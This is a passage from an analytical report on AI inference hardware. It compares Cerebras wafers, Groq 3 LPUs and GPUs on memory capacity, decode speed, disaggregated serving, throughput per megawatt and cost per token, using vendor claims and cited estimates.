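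A B300 has to do about 1,900 four-bit operations on each byte it reads to keep its arithmetic units busy, which takes a large batch. Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026) calculate in *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* that the WSE-3 needs only 0.74 operations per byte. In principle, the WSE-3 can use all its arithmetic capacity on a single user's request, while a GPU serving one request uses a fraction of a percent.

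SRAM also has lower latency than HBM, which takes hundreds of nanoseconds to start delivering data, however wide the connection. These delays add up during decode because each of its many small steps depends on the one before. They can take up most of the time when serving a single user, but matter less in a large batch, where the work in each step takes much longer than the wait.

The drawback of SRAM is that it stores less data than DRAM in the same area. An SRAM cell normally uses six transistors to store a bit, while a DRAM cell uses one transistor and a capacitor. SRAM covers half of the WSE-3's area, yet its 44 GB is less than a sixth of the HBM attached to one B300. The silicon area of one WSE-3 would make about 27 Blackwell GPUs with a total of 7.8 TB of HBM, although the HBM requires separate memory wafers.

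Newer manufacturing processes no longer add much SRAM. Cerebras's first wafer had 18 GB of SRAM and its second had 40 GB, but the third, a full process generation later, has only 10% more than the second. Xie and colleagues note that the most common version of TSMC's 3-nanometer process doesn't shrink SRAM cells at all. A designer who wants more SRAM therefore has to give up arithmetic units or add a second layer of silicon.

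### Cerebras's WSE-3

Chip makers print the same pattern many times on a wafer and then saw the wafer into separate dies. A lithography machine can expose at most 858 mm² at a time, which limits the size of an ordinary die. Cerebras leaves the dies joined. Its WSE-3 is a single 46,225 mm² piece of silicon with 84 identical dies in a 12 × 7 grid, and its wiring runs across the strips where the saw would normally cut.

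A piece of silicon this large always has defects. Cerebras builds 970,000 small cores into each wafer and enables 900,000 of them. Each core is only about 0.05 mm², so a defect wastes very little silicon. For every batch of wafers, the company orders a custom set of masks for the upper wiring layers, which route data around the bad cores. This adds to the cost, but Xie and colleagues report that nearly all the wafers are good enough to use in a server.

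Cerebras advertises 125 PFLOP/s of 16-bit arithmetic for its wafer-scale chip, but seven-eighths of that consists of multiplications by zero, which the cores skip and Cerebras counts as done. Most language models have few zeros among their weights, so the relevant figure is the dense throughput, 15.6 PFLOP/s. A Blackwell GPU reaches about 2.5 PFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so the wafer has roughly the 16-bit throughput of six GPUs. A single B300 GPU reaches about the same throughput as the wafer when it uses FP4 instead of 16-bit arithmetic.

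The wafer's weak point is its external bandwidth. All its outside connections together carry 150 GB/s, a sixth of what one Blackwell GPU can send to neighboring GPUs. Xie and colleagues trace this to the way TSMC makes the wafer, which requires all 84 dies to be identical so that the wires between them line up. To add network circuits at the edge, Cerebras would have to add them to every die, including those in the middle, where they would connect to nothing and block the paths between cores.

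Filling the wafer's memory over these connections takes 0.3 seconds, so the weights have to stay on the wafer. GPUs in a rack can split each layer and exchange partial results at every step, but the wafers don't have the bandwidth for that. Cerebras instead runs a pipeline in which each wafer holds a few consecutive layers and passes only the activations to the next wafer, about 14 KB per token for a model like Kimi K2.6. Each request occupies one stage at a time, so some wafers will be idle unless there are at least as many concurrent requests as wafers.

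In August 2026 Cerebras announced the CS-4, a system with three faster wafers called WSE-3 Turbo. 凤凰网's *30倍速度碾压英伟达GPU！Cerebras发布CS-4加速器* (2026) lists 750 PFLOP/s, 129.6 PB/s of memory bandwidth and 7.2 Tb/s of network bandwidth for the three together. Each wafer therefore has about 43 PB/s of memory bandwidth, 300 GB/s of network bandwidth and, if the sparsity assumption is the same, about 31 PFLOP/s of dense arithmetic. The delay between wafers fell from about 5 microseconds to 2. The Turbo still has 44 GB of SRAM, according to ServerNews' *Cerebras представила ИИ-стойки CS-4 с тремя разогнанными царь-ускорителями WSE-3 Turbo* (2026), so it should run a model faster than the original wafer but can't hold a larger one.

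### Groq's LPU

Groq's Language Processing Unit (LPU) is much smaller than Cerebras's WSE-3 but has much more off-chip bandwidth. Nvidia licensed the technology in December 2025 and sells the third generation as the Groq 3 LPU. Each chip has 500 MB of SRAM, about a ninetieth of the WSE-3's memory, and does 1.2 PFLOP/s in FP8. Its 96 links together carry about 1.25 TB/s in each direction, eight times as much as the WSE-3's.

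The other difference from a GPU is scheduling. Like a TPU, an LPU relies on its compiler instead of scheduling hardware, but Groq's compiler also fixes the timing of every instruction. It plans the whole program in advance, including where each piece of data is, which unit processes it and when the result moves on. According to NVIDIA, the LPU has units for matrix multiplication, simple functions and rearranging data, all of which work on 320-byte blocks.

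The compiler schedules network traffic along with the arithmetic, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026), a report on a talk by Nvidia's Groq team. Each chip is both a processor and a router, and the network needs no flow control because the compiler has already planned the traffic. This only works if hundreds of chips stay synchronized, so the links use a protocol that corrects for small differences between the chips' clocks.

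A fixed schedule avoids unexpected delays, which matter most when each step is very short. It is less convenient when the work depends on the data, as in a mixture-of-experts model, where the compiler can't know which experts a token will need. It also makes new models slow to prepare. *The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that compiling a program for the newer accelerators it tested could take up to 5,000 times as long as for a GPU.

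Golden and colleagues also found that Groq's speed advantage shrinks as the model grows. On individual operations, first-generation Groq chips were up to 300 times faster than an H100. But holding Llama 3.1 70B takes between 2 and 576 accelerators, depending on the type, and Groq needs the most because its chips have the least memory. In an estimate of decode for one user with a 128,000-token context, Groq was among the best options only if communication between chips took no time. The Groq 3 has more memory and faster links than the chip in that study, so it should lose less of its advantage on large models.

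### How many chips one model needs

Kimi K2.6, the trillion-parameter model in the earlier GB200 example, takes up 500 GB with four-bit weights. At 44 GB per wafer, that requires 12 wafers, which hold 528 GB in total and leave 28 GB for KV caches. A request of 8,500 tokens has a cache of about 0.27 GB, so the 12 wafers can work on roughly 100 requests at once.

Groq 3 LPUs hold half a gigabyte each, so the weights alone need 1,000 chips. Nvidia puts 256 in a rack. Four racks have 512 GB, which leaves room for about 45 requests. A single GB200 NVL72 has 13.4 TB of HBM and could store the weights and nearly 49,000 caches. (Speed would limit it to far fewer, the roughly 11,400 users estimated earlier.)

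| System | Fast memory | Left after weights | Requests of 8,500 tokens | Requests of 88,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 WSE-3 wafers | 528 GB | 28 GB | 100 | 10 |
| 24 WSE-3 wafers | 1,056 GB | 556 GB | 2,100 | 200 |
| 1,024 Groq 3 LPUs | 512 GB | 12 GB | 45 | 4 |
| One GB200 NVL72 | 13,400 GB | 12,900 GB | 49,000 | 4,700 |

The smallest system that can hold the model, 12 wafers, is a poor way to run it because the weights take up most of the memory. Each additional wafer adds room for about 165 short requests, so doubling the system to 24 wafers multiplies the number of requests it can hold by 20. With the long contexts of coding agents, the 12-wafer system is hardly workable because it has room for only ten requests, too few to keep the wafers busy.

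Cerebras (2026) stores Kimi K2.6's weights in their original four-bit format and converts them to 16 bits for the arithmetic, so the model needs at least 12 wafers. Eight-bit weights would require at least 23. The table assumes an eight-bit cache, and a 16-bit cache would halve the number of requests.

#### Cerebras's own example

Cerebras has published its own calculation for Kimi K3, a newer and larger model. *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras* (Chieng, 2026) rounds the model's size to 3 trillion parameters, while LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) gives 2.8 trillion. With four-bit weights, 3 trillion parameters take up 1.5 TB, or about 16 GB for each of the 93 layers.

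The model uses full attention in 24 layers, which keep keys and values for every token. The other 69 layers use linear attention, which replaces the growing cache with a state of fixed size. Two linear-attention layers fit on one wafer, so the 69 take 35 wafers. Each full-attention layer gets its own wafer, which leaves 28 GB on that wafer for the cache. The total is 59 wafers, although 35 would be enough for the weights alone.

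Chieng assumes an average request of 256,000 tokens. If K3 stores 512 eight-bit numbers per token in each full-attention layer, as K2.6 does, a request uses 0.13 GB on each of those wafers, and the system can work on about 210 requests at once. On the same assumption, one GB200 rack can hold about 3,800 requests.

#### Moving caches off the wafer

A server can also keep part of the cache off the chip. According to Xie and colleagues, each CS-3, the system built around one WSE-3, comes with a separate machine that has 6 TB of ordinary DDR5 memory for this purpose. Twelve of these machines have 72 TB in total, enough for 26,000 sessions of 88,000 tokens.

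Offloading the cache to DDR5 works well for sessions that are waiting for a tool or a person. To resume one, each wafer loads its own twelfth of the 2.7 GB cache, which takes about 1.5 milliseconds at the full 150 GB/s. Offloading doesn't work for a request that is producing tokens, because attention reads the whole cache for each new token. Fetching the cache from DDR5 every time would limit the twelve wafers to about 650 tokens per second across all users. With offloading, the system can keep thousands of sessions open, but it can still decode only about ten of them at once.

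LPU trays also have DRAM, up to 384 GB for every eight chips. But Nvidia mainly addresses the memory limit by running LPUs beside Rubin GPUs, which hold the cache and handle attention. The LPUs then need to store little more than the expert weights, but these make up nearly all of Kimi's 500 GB, so the system still needs about 1,000 LPUs.

### Measured speeds

Most of the published speeds come from the vendors, or from tests on private endpoints that they provided.

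| Model | Hardware | Tokens per second, one user | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 (1 trillion parameters) | Cerebras | 981 | Artificial Analysis, May 2026, private endpoint |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Cerebras | up to 750 | Cerebras, August 2026 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Cerebras CS-4 | over 4,400 | Cerebras, August 2026 |
| Gemma 4 31B, with 100,000 tokens of context | Groq 3 LPX | 3,401 | Artificial Analysis, August 2026, private endpoint |

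The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested Kimi with 10,000-token prompts and found Cerebras 6.7 times as fast as the next-fastest cloud service, which used GPUs. Cerebras reports that in the same benchmark, Gemini 3.5 Flash produced 181 tokens per second, and Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each produced about 60. The models and hardware both differed, so these speeds show what users were getting at the time but can't be used to compare the chips.

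GPT-5.6 Sol is the most significant entry because it is one of OpenAI's own large models. Er (2026), in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*, describes the service as initially open to a select group of customers. In May, Xie and colleagues judged Cerebras's chips economical only for relatively small models and expected fewer than 1,000 tokens per second on models with more than a trillion parameters and long contexts. Sol's speed fits that forecast if the model has more than a trillion parameters. Whether the service is economical depends on the number of wafers it uses and its price.

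StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* points out that the Groq result compares Nvidia's private test system with live public services, which have other customers to serve. Nvidia's system was four times as fast as the nearest of them, apparently a Cerebras CS-3. Nvidia also says a whole rack decodes 11,000 tokens per second on the same model. If that rate and the per-user speed describe the same configuration, the rack's 256 chips were serving about three users at full speed.

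These speeds are also far below what the memory bandwidth would allow. Kimi K2.6 uses 32 billion weights, or 16 GB, for each token. A wafer could read that much in less than a microsecond at 21 PB/s, and passing a token through 12 wafers adds about 60 microseconds. At 981 tokens per second, each token took 1,020 microseconds on average, even though speculative decoding produces several tokens per step. The rest of the time presumably went to communication within each wafer, the long chain of dependent steps and the work of other requests. The WSE-3 has 2,600 times the bandwidth of a B300, but that ratio is a very poor guide to how much faster a user's answer arrives.

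Cerebras' *The Fastest AI Just Got Faster* (2026) says the CS-4 exceeds 1,000 tokens per second on models of more than 10 trillion parameters, but doesn't name a model. At four bits per parameter, a 10-trillion-parameter model would need 114 wafers. At 2 microseconds per hop, each token would spend about 230 microseconds moving between wafers, leaving about three quarters of the millisecond available per token for computation and other delays. The links between wafers therefore don't rule out the claimed speed, but the system would be much larger than any for which Cerebras has published a measurement.

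### Long agent contexts

*The Inference Shift* (2026), an essay in the technology business newsletter Stratechery, makes the main case against these chips. It argues that Cerebras no longer makes much sense once a model or its cache outgrows the on-chip memory. It also argues that agents working without a person in the loop have little use for fast tokens, because a job that runs overnight can use slower, cheaper memory. The essay predicts that such agents will be by far the largest market and that fast answers for people will be a relatively small one.

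The data on context lengths support the first part. Xie and colleagues collected about 432,000 requests from coding agents and found a median length of 96,300 tokens. Almost half exceeded 128,000 tokens, then the longest context Cerebras accepted on its public service. Cerebras had been planning for an average of 64,000, but by October its example used 256,000.

Yet the Groq test shows that a chip can still be very fast with a long context. The test reached 3,400 tokens per second with a context of 100,000 tokens, though on a small model of 31 billion parameters. A long context mainly reduces the number of users an SRAM system can serve. In the table above, going from 8,500 to 88,000 tokens cuts the number of requests by about 90% on every system, which leaves thousands on the GPU rack and ten on the twelve wafers.

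Model designers are reducing this problem by shrinking the cache. On the assumption used above, Kimi K3 stores about 12 KB of cache per token, compared with 31 KB for K2.6, although K3 is almost three times as large. A smaller cache also helps GPUs, but it helps most on chips with the least memory.

Chip makers plan to stack memory on top of the processor. Nvidia's roadmap includes a later Groq chip, the LP40, with additional layers of SRAM. Cerebras plans to put stacked DRAM on its CS-6 wafer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026). DRAM would add much more capacity than SRAM could. Its bandwidth is lower, but the wafer already has more bandwidth than it needs. But bonding a second wafer to one that already works as a single chip is difficult, and Xie and colleagues doubt both the plan's timing and its feasibility.

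An operator can also choose a smaller model. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark runs on Cerebras at up to 2,000 tokens per second. Xie and colleagues identify it as a version of GPT-OSS-120B trained on the outputs of the full GPT-5.3-Codex. With four-bit weights, a model of 120 billion parameters takes up 60 GB. Two wafers can hold it with 28 GB to spare, the same amount left over when twelve wafers hold Kimi K2.6.

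Some customers prefer speed to the best available model. At SemiAnalysis, where Xie works, 80% of AI spending in April went to the fast mode of Claude Opus 4.6, which cost six times as much for 2.5 times the speed. Many of the firm's engineers kept using Opus 4.6 when the newer Opus 4.7 came out without a fast mode. But this is one firm with an unusually large AI budget, and its engineers were working alongside the agent. Its spending doesn't contradict the essay's prediction, which concerns agents that nobody is waiting for.

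The objection is therefore strongest for unattended work, where tokens per dollar matter more than the speed of each answer. Nvidia's own charts support it there. ServeTheHome reports that in the configurations the Groq team showed, moving more of the work from GPUs to LPUs raised the speed for each user but lowered total output per unit of power.

### Faster software on GPUs

GPUs also generate tokens for a single user much more slowly than their memory bandwidth allows. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* give the example of GLM-5, a 744-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on a server with eight B200s. In FP4, the server has to read about 21 GB of weights per token. Its memory bandwidth of 64 TB/s would allow about 3,000 tokens per second, even without speculative decoding. With prompts of 8,000 tokens, the fastest result from conventional software was 181 tokens per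 second, on a GB300 rack.

Much of the loss occurs because a conventional serving program runs as thousands of small GPU programs, called kernels, one after another. Each kernel has to wait for the previous one to finish, then start up and write its own results to HBM. These delays matter little when a kernel has a large batch to process, but at hundreds of tokens per second for one user they take up most of the time.

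TileRT, an open-source decode engine, compiles the whole decode stage into one program that stays on the GPU. Some groups of threads fetch the next data while others calculate, and intermediate results move through on-chip memory instead of HBM. TileRT can also give GPUs different jobs. For GLM-5.1, one GPU selects the earlier tokens that matter for the next step, and the other seven compute attention. As with Groq, the compiler plans much of the work in advance, but TileRT runs on hardware that many operators already own.

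On one B200 server, TileRT reached 494 tokens per second with 1,000-token prompts and 340 with 8,000-token prompts. The 340 figure is nearly twice the best conventional result, although TileRT used FP8 and the GB300 rack used the faster FP4. The Cerebras wafer's 981 tokens per second on Kimi K2.6 was 6.7 times the speed of the best GPU service in May, but it is only about 2.9 times TileRT's 340 on GLM-5. GLM-5 uses somewhat more weights per token than Kimi K2.6, so the gap on the same model may be smaller.

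TileRT is fast, but in August it could serve only one request at a time on each decode server. It processed 160 tokens per second per GPU, counting both input and output. A GB300 system with 12 concurrent requests processed 240 per GPU and still gave each user 154 tokens per second. TileRT also supported only a few models, because each new design needs its own carefully planned program, a difficulty Cerebras and Groq share.

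Xiaomi and Z.ai already use TileRT for paid high-speed services. SemiAnalysis argues that its main attraction is flexibility, because an operator can move GPUs between fast and ordinary service as demand changes, while a company that buys too many dedicated chips is left with idle hardware. This argument is strong for a provider with uncertain demand for speed, but weaker for a company like OpenAI that can keep dedicated chips busy for years.

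HBM bandwidth limits how fast GPUs can generate tokens, however good their software is. The limit is lowest for dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Without speculative decoding, a dense model with 70 billion parameters in FP8 could reach about 900 tokens per second on eight B200s, and Cerebras has served such models faster than an eight-GPU server can. Eight Rubin GPUs would raise the limit to about 2,500 tokens per second. However, SemiAnalysis notes that GPU memory latency has not improved between generations, so much of that gain would again depend on software.

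## Dividing one request between different kinds of chip

Cerebras's wafers and Groq's LPUs decode quickly but have little memory, and the wafers also do little arithmetic per watt. GPUs decode more slowly, but they have more memory than either and do more arithmetic per watt than the wafers. Nvidia, Amazon, AMD and Cerebras have therefore announced systems in which an SRAM chip handles only part of each request and a chip with HBM does the rest.

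### Prefill on one group of chips, decode on another

Disaggregated serving means running prefill and decode on separate groups of chips. Talpade (2026), in *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference*, describes the software for it, which handles a request in four steps:

1. A routing program assigns the request to a group of prefill chips and a group of decode chips.
2. The prefill chips process the prompt and build its KV cache.
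3. A transfer program copies the cache over the network into the decode chips' memory.
4. The decode chips generate the answer.

Both groups can use the same kind of chip. When one GPU handles both stages, a long new prompt can delay answers already in progress, and the operator has to find one configuration for two very different workloads. Quilici and colleagues report that Nvidia's most competitive GB200 and GB300 results on DeepSeek V4 Pro rely on separating the stages. On AMD's MI355X, separation brought only slight gains at high throughput and made low-latency service worse. The best GPU results therefore already include the benefit of separation, and a specialized decode chip has to improve on those results.

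### How much time a faster decode chip saves

Suppose a request needs *a* seconds of prefill and *b* seconds of decode on a GPU. If a second chip decodes *k* times as fast and moving the cache takes *t* seconds, the total falls from *a* + *b* to

time = a + b/k + t

The table assumes that the GPU decodes 100 tokens per second for each user and that the second chip decodes 1,000, which is close to Cerebras's measured speed on Kimi K2.6. The assumed prefill speed is 12,800 tokens per second, based on the AgentX test in which computing 32,000 tokens took about 2.5 seconds. The cache is assumed to be the same size as Kimi's and to move between the chips at 150 GB/s, the external bandwidth of one WSE-3.

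| Request | Prefill, s | Decode on GPU, s | Transfer, s | GPU alone, s | Two chips, s | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat: 1,024 tokens in, 1,024 out | 0.08 | 10.24 | under 0.001 | 10.32 | 1.10 | 9.3 |
| Agent: 88,000 in (95% cached), 413 out | 0.34 | 4.13 | 0.02 | 4.47 | 0.77 | 5.8 |
| Agent: 88,000 in (none cached), 413 out | 6.88 | 4.13 | 0.02 | 11.01 | 7.31 | 1.5 |

The chat request gets nearly the full tenfold gain because almost all its time goes to decode. The agent request gets much of it too, but only because the server already has 95% of the prompt in its cache. Without the cache, prefill would take most of the time, and even an infinitely fast decode chip would make the request only 1.6 times as fast.

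An agent also spends time running tools, which neither chip speeds up. If each cached request leads to a two-second test run, the gain for the whole turn drops from 5.8 to 2.3.

The transfer hardly matters here, even though the table's figures include sending the whole 2.7 GB cache each time. Xie and colleagues are more concerned about it. They estimate that moving a cache on or off the wafers takes several milliseconds, and say these delays also complicate batching and make it harder to keep the hardware busy. These problems affect how many users a system can serve more than how long each user waits.

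Matching the two groups to the workload is a bigger problem. In the table, the ratio of prefill time to fast decode time differs about 200-fold between the chat request and the uncached agent request. An operator who buys hardware for one mix will have idle chips when the mix changes. IEEE ComSoc's *AWS to deploy AI inference chips from Cerebras in its data centers* therefore recommends the split for large, stable workloads. It notes that most customers run a mixture, for which serving both stages on the same chips is still better. Using GPUs for prefill reduces the risk because an operator can give them other work when few prompts arrive.

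### Attention on GPUs, feed-forward layers on SRAM chips

A system can also divide decode itself. In each layer of a language model, a feed-forward network (FFN) follows attention. The FFN processes each token separately and uses only fixed weights, not the KV cache. In a mixture-of-experts model, the experts are FFNs and contain nearly all the model's weights.

Batching therefore helps the FFNs, whose weights all users share, much more than attention, which reads a separate cache for each user. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, explain how a system can exploit this by keeping the caches and attention on GPUs and putting the experts on LPUs. For every layer:

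1. The GPUs compute attention for each user's new token.
2. A router chooses the experts for each token.
3. The GPUs send the token's data to the LPUs that hold those experts, a step called dispatch.
4. The LPUs compute the experts' outputs and send them back, a step called combine.
5. The GPUs begin the next layer.

If the server processed the whole batch at once, each group of chips would sit idle while the other worked. It therefore divides the batch into smaller ones, so the GPUs can process one while the LPUs process another. Patel and colleagues call this ping-pong pipelining. They trace the wider technique to MegaScale-Infer and Step-3, from the Chinese companies ByteDance and StepFun respectively.

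Little data goes back and forth, about 14 KB per token in each direction for a model like Kimi K2.6 if the GPU sends only one copy. The difficulty is the number of trips. At 400 tokens per second per user, with speculative decoding producing three tokens per step, a step can last at most 7.5 milliseconds. Kimi K2.6 has 61 layers, which leaves 123 microseconds per layer for attention, dispatch, the experts and combine. NVIDIA says data has to travel between the racks only once per full-attention layer, so a model such as Kimi K3, which has 24 full-attention layers out of 93, should be easier to divide.

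These trips between GPUs and LPUs have less bandwidth available than the LPU's specifications suggest, because most of an LPU's links go to other LPUs. In the production design that Patel and colleagues describe, each LPU has a single 100 Gb/s connection to a programmable chip, which translates the traffic to Ethernet for the GPUs. This connection provides about a hundredth of the LPU's total link bandwidth.

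#### Why the benefit shrinks in a large batch

The earlier Kimi example shows when it helps to move the experts. A GB200 rack takes 0.87 milliseconds to read all the weights and about 4.7 microseconds to read one agent's 88,000-token cache.

With 100 agents in the batch, reading the caches takes 0.47 milliseconds, so the weights account for 65% of the reading time. Moving the weights off the GPUs could make each step up to 2.8 times as fast. With 1,000 agents, the caches take 4.7 milliseconds and the weights account for only 16% of the reading time, so the split could make each step at most 1.2 times as fast. LPUs therefore help most when an operator runs small batches to give each user a high speed.

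These ratios leave out the fixed delays in each step, which Epoch AI put at 5 milliseconds on real Blackwell systems. LPUs can avoid some of the delay, but the GPUs still have to start and finish their share of every layer.

Patel and colleagues give another reason for the split. Once the experts are moved elsewhere, a GPU can use all its HBM for caches, which allows larger batches. For Kimi, the gain is minor on a whole rack, where the weights occupy only 4% of the memory, but larger on a server with eight B300s, where they occupy 22%.

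#### Using LPUs to draft

LPUs can also run the small draft model in speculative decoding, while GPUs run the large model that checks the draft model's guesses. Only the drafted tokens and the results of the check travel between the chips, so this division puts the least load on the network. Patel and colleagues estimate that speculation usually adds 1.5 to 2 tokens to the output of each step. A faster drafter produces guesses sooner but doesn't make the large model accept more of them.

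### Nvidia's Groq racks

In December 2025 Nvidia paid Groq $20 billion to license its technology and hired most of its staff. Patel and colleagues argue that an acquisition would probably have failed an antitrust review, and that the license gave Nvidia the technology and people at once. Less than four months later, Nvidia presented the LPX, a rack of 256 LPUs designed to go beside its Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, which holds 72 Rubin GPUs. Groq remains a separate cloud company and is now a customer for the racks.

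NVIDIA (2026) announced in August that the LPX was in full production, with the cloud provider Nebius as the first to adopt it and planning to bring it into service later in the year. 凤凰网's *英伟达高管称Groq机架已全面量产 AI推理“低延迟”大战升温* (2026) quotes Dion Harris, a senior director at Nvidia, as saying that the aim is to use a suitable processor for each part of the work, not to replace GPUs. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had earlier spoken of giving Groq chips about a quarter of the data-center space meant for coding, and the rest to Vera Rubin alone.

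Nvidia claims that the combined system delivers up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt for trillion-parameter models. According to daily.dev's *Inside NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX*, a summary of Nvidia's technical post, this figure is relative to a GB200 NVL72 and applies at 400 tokens per second per user. Nvidia's product page labels the performance as projected.

It isn't entirely clear which model the claim refers to. According to CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU*, Nvidia vice president Ian Buck spoke of a GPT model with 1 trillion parameters, but the product page lists a 2-trillion-parameter model for its fastest services, with 400,000 tokens of cached context.

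The result of the comparison depends more on the speed chosen than on the model. Epoch estimates that a Blackwell rack can't reach even 200 tokens per second per user without speculative decoding, so 400 is probably near its limit. Close to that limit, a GPU rack can serve very few users, so any system that can comfortably run faster will have an enormous percentage advantage. At the 35 to 60 tokens per second of many current services, the advantage would be much smaller. The comparison also includes the change from Blackwell to Rubin, which has nothing to do with LPUs.

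The independent evidence is more limited. In the Artificial Analysis test of Gemma 4 31B, the LPX was about as fast with 10,000 tokens of context as with 100,000, which is good evidence that long contexts don't slow the LPUs down on a small model. But the test didn't measure power, and the model fits in one rack's SRAM. A trillion-parameter model requires several racks, and Nvidia's published curve for a 2-trillion-parameter model running on both kinds of chip is a projection.

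Nvidia also advertises ten times the revenue per watt, a figure that depends on prices as much as output. It assumes a price of $45 per million tokens for a premium service and $6 for a slower one. At those prices, a megawatt of the premium service would earn as much as a megawatt of the slower one while producing less than a seventh as many tokens.

#### No more prefill-only GPU

Nvidia planned to use GDDR7 in the Rubin CPX, its prefill GPU, because prefill needs less bandwidth and GDDR7 is cheaper than HBM. It dropped the CPX from its presentations in March. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX* describes the LPX as the replacement for the planned CPX rack. Company representatives said in a press session that Nvidia was concentrating on LPUs for decode, according to user nl, who quoted the session in the SemiWiki forum thread *Inside NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX*.

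That leaves no prefill-only GPU on the roadmap. Agents may be part of the reason, because a server that already has 95% of a prompt in its cache has little prefill left for a dedicated chip.

### Cerebras with Trainium, AMD and Nvidia

Cerebras has chosen the simpler split, in which another company's chips do prefill and Cerebras wafers do all of decode. The wafer has enough external bandwidth to receive a cache once per turn.

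Amazon (2026) announced the first of these partnerships in March. Trainium chips would process prompts, CS-3 systems would generate the answers, and customers would get access through Amazon's Bedrock service within a couple of months. Cerebras claimed the pairing would provide five times as much high-speed capacity, but neither company gave a per-megawatt figure or a user speed for this claim. In November, Talpade still listed Amazon among Cerebras's early-access partners.

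Amazon has also built its own decode chip. Dotson (2026), in *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*, reports that Amazon's 1.1-trillion-parameter Ergo model runs at 400 tokens per second on Trainium3 alone and at up to 2,200 when the new SRAM chip handles decode, which makes *k* about 5.5 at most. The Trainium3SR entered limited preview on December 1, so Amazon now has two systems for the same job, one of which doesn't need Cerebras hardware.

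The only measurement of throughput per megawatt from a mixed system in service comes from Cerebras's work with AMD. On November 14, Cerebras switched a public GPT-OSS-120B service from CS-3s alone to AMD GPUs for prefill and CS-3s for decode. Talpade reports that throughput per megawatt rose fivefold with no loss of speed for users. Julie Choi, Cerebras's marketing chief, had promised the same gain in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *Disaggregated AI inference with Cerebras and AMD* (2026).

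The baseline is a Cerebras system, not a GPU, so the result mainly shows how poorly the wafer handles prefill. If wafers spend a share *f* of their time on prefill, removing that work multiplies their decode output by 1/(1 − *f*). Unless the change also allowed larger batches, a fivefold gain requires *f* to be at least 80%, and higher still if the GPUs' power is counted.

Such a high share is plausible. The WSE-3 draws about 25 kW for 15.6 PFLOP/s of dense 16-bit arithmetic. A B300 does nearly three times as much per watt in the same format, and about 17 times as much in FP4. Cerebras promised the same factor of five with Trainium as with AMD, which suggests that the factor depends more on moving work off the wafer than on which chip does that work.

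On December 1 Cerebras added Nvidia as a partner. Nvidia describes a system with GB300 NVL72 racks for prefill and CS-3s for decode, due in Cerebras's cloud before the end of the year, with Vera Rubin, CS-4 and CS-5 to follow in 2027. The announcement gives no figure for the promised increase in throughput per megawatt. Nvidia now sells GPUs for this system and also offers the LPX for the same premium market.

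The table summarizes the companies' claims as of early December 2026. A dash means that they have published no figure.

| System | Status | Claimed throughput per megawatt | Speed for each user | Independent measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin NVL72 and Groq 3 LPX | Full production | Up to 35× GB200 NVL72 (projected) | 400 tokens/s | Speed only, on a 31-billion-parameter model |
| Trainium and Cerebras CS-3 | Early access | – | – | – |
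| Trainium3 and Trainium3SR | Limited preview | – | Up to 2,200 tokens/s | – |
| AMD Instinct and Cerebras CS-3 | In service | 5× CS-3 alone | Same as CS-3 alone | – |
| GB300 NVL72 and Cerebras CS-3 | Due in 2026 | – | – | – |

### SRAM chips inside the GPU baseline

These partnerships make it harder to compare specialized chips with GPUs. Nvidia presents the LPX as an extension of Vera Rubin, so Nvidia's performance figures include the gain from the LPX's SRAM chips. A forecaster who treats the 35-fold improvement as GPU progress and then adds a further gain for specialized chips counts the LPUs' contribution twice.

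Suppose a new GPU doubles throughput at a given speed, and adding LPUs raises the total gain to a factor of three. The LPUs then contribute a factor of 1.5. The vendor's figure of three already includes that contribution, so multiplying it by 1.5 again would give 4.5 and overstate the system's throughput by 50%.

Nvidia's figures aren't enough to separate the two contributions. StorageReview reports a claim of up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt for Vera Rubin without LPUs. This is close to 35, but the baseline is the GB300 instead of the GB200, and the workload is coding with 140,000 tokens of context, so dividing one number by the other wouldn't reliably show how much the LPUs add. A fair test would run the same model at the same speed on Rubin racks with and without LPUs, and count the power of every rack.

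The result would also depend on the speed chosen, because in Nvidia's charts LPUs raise speed but lower total output per unit of power. If an operator followed Huang's suggestion and power divided as space does, a quarter of the power would go to LPUs. The mixed system would then have to produce a third more tokens per GPU to match a site filled with GPUs. It may well do so at several hundred tokens per second for each user, where GPUs are inefficient. For an overnight job in large batches, the estimate above gives a gain from moving the experts of a factor of at most 1.2, which would not be enough.

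## Tokens per dollar compared with GPUs

A system that produces fewer tokens per megawatt can still produce more tokens per dollar if it is cheap enough. A low cost per million tokens can come from high output or a low hourly cost, so it doesn't necessarily mean that each chip produces more tokens.

### Whose hourly cost

The hourly cost of a chip depends on whether a company makes, buys or rents it. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) puts Google's own cost of running an Ironwood chip at $1.03 an hour, and its results imply about $1.21 for a company that buys the chip from Google. Spheron, a GPU rental company, estimates that Anthropic pays about $1.60 an hour to rent one, and notes that Google had published no price for Ironwood more than two months after the chip's general release.

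The gap between the cost of owning a chip and the price of renting it can be wider for GPUs. SemiAnalysis' *Llama 3.3 70B · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of owning an H100 at $1.17 an hour, while *TPU vs GPU*, from the newsletter Trelis, lists a rental price of $2.99 an hour. NVIDIA uses the rental price when it calculates cost per million tokens. A comparison is fair only if it uses the same kind of cost for both chips.

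The workload matters just as much. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs*, a live page of results, compares two workloads on a B200 running the same model at 100 tokens per second per user. A million tokens cost $0.044 with 8,000 new tokens in and 1,000 out, but $0.007 with replayed coding agents, because the server then reuses most of each prompt.

### The September test of Ironwood

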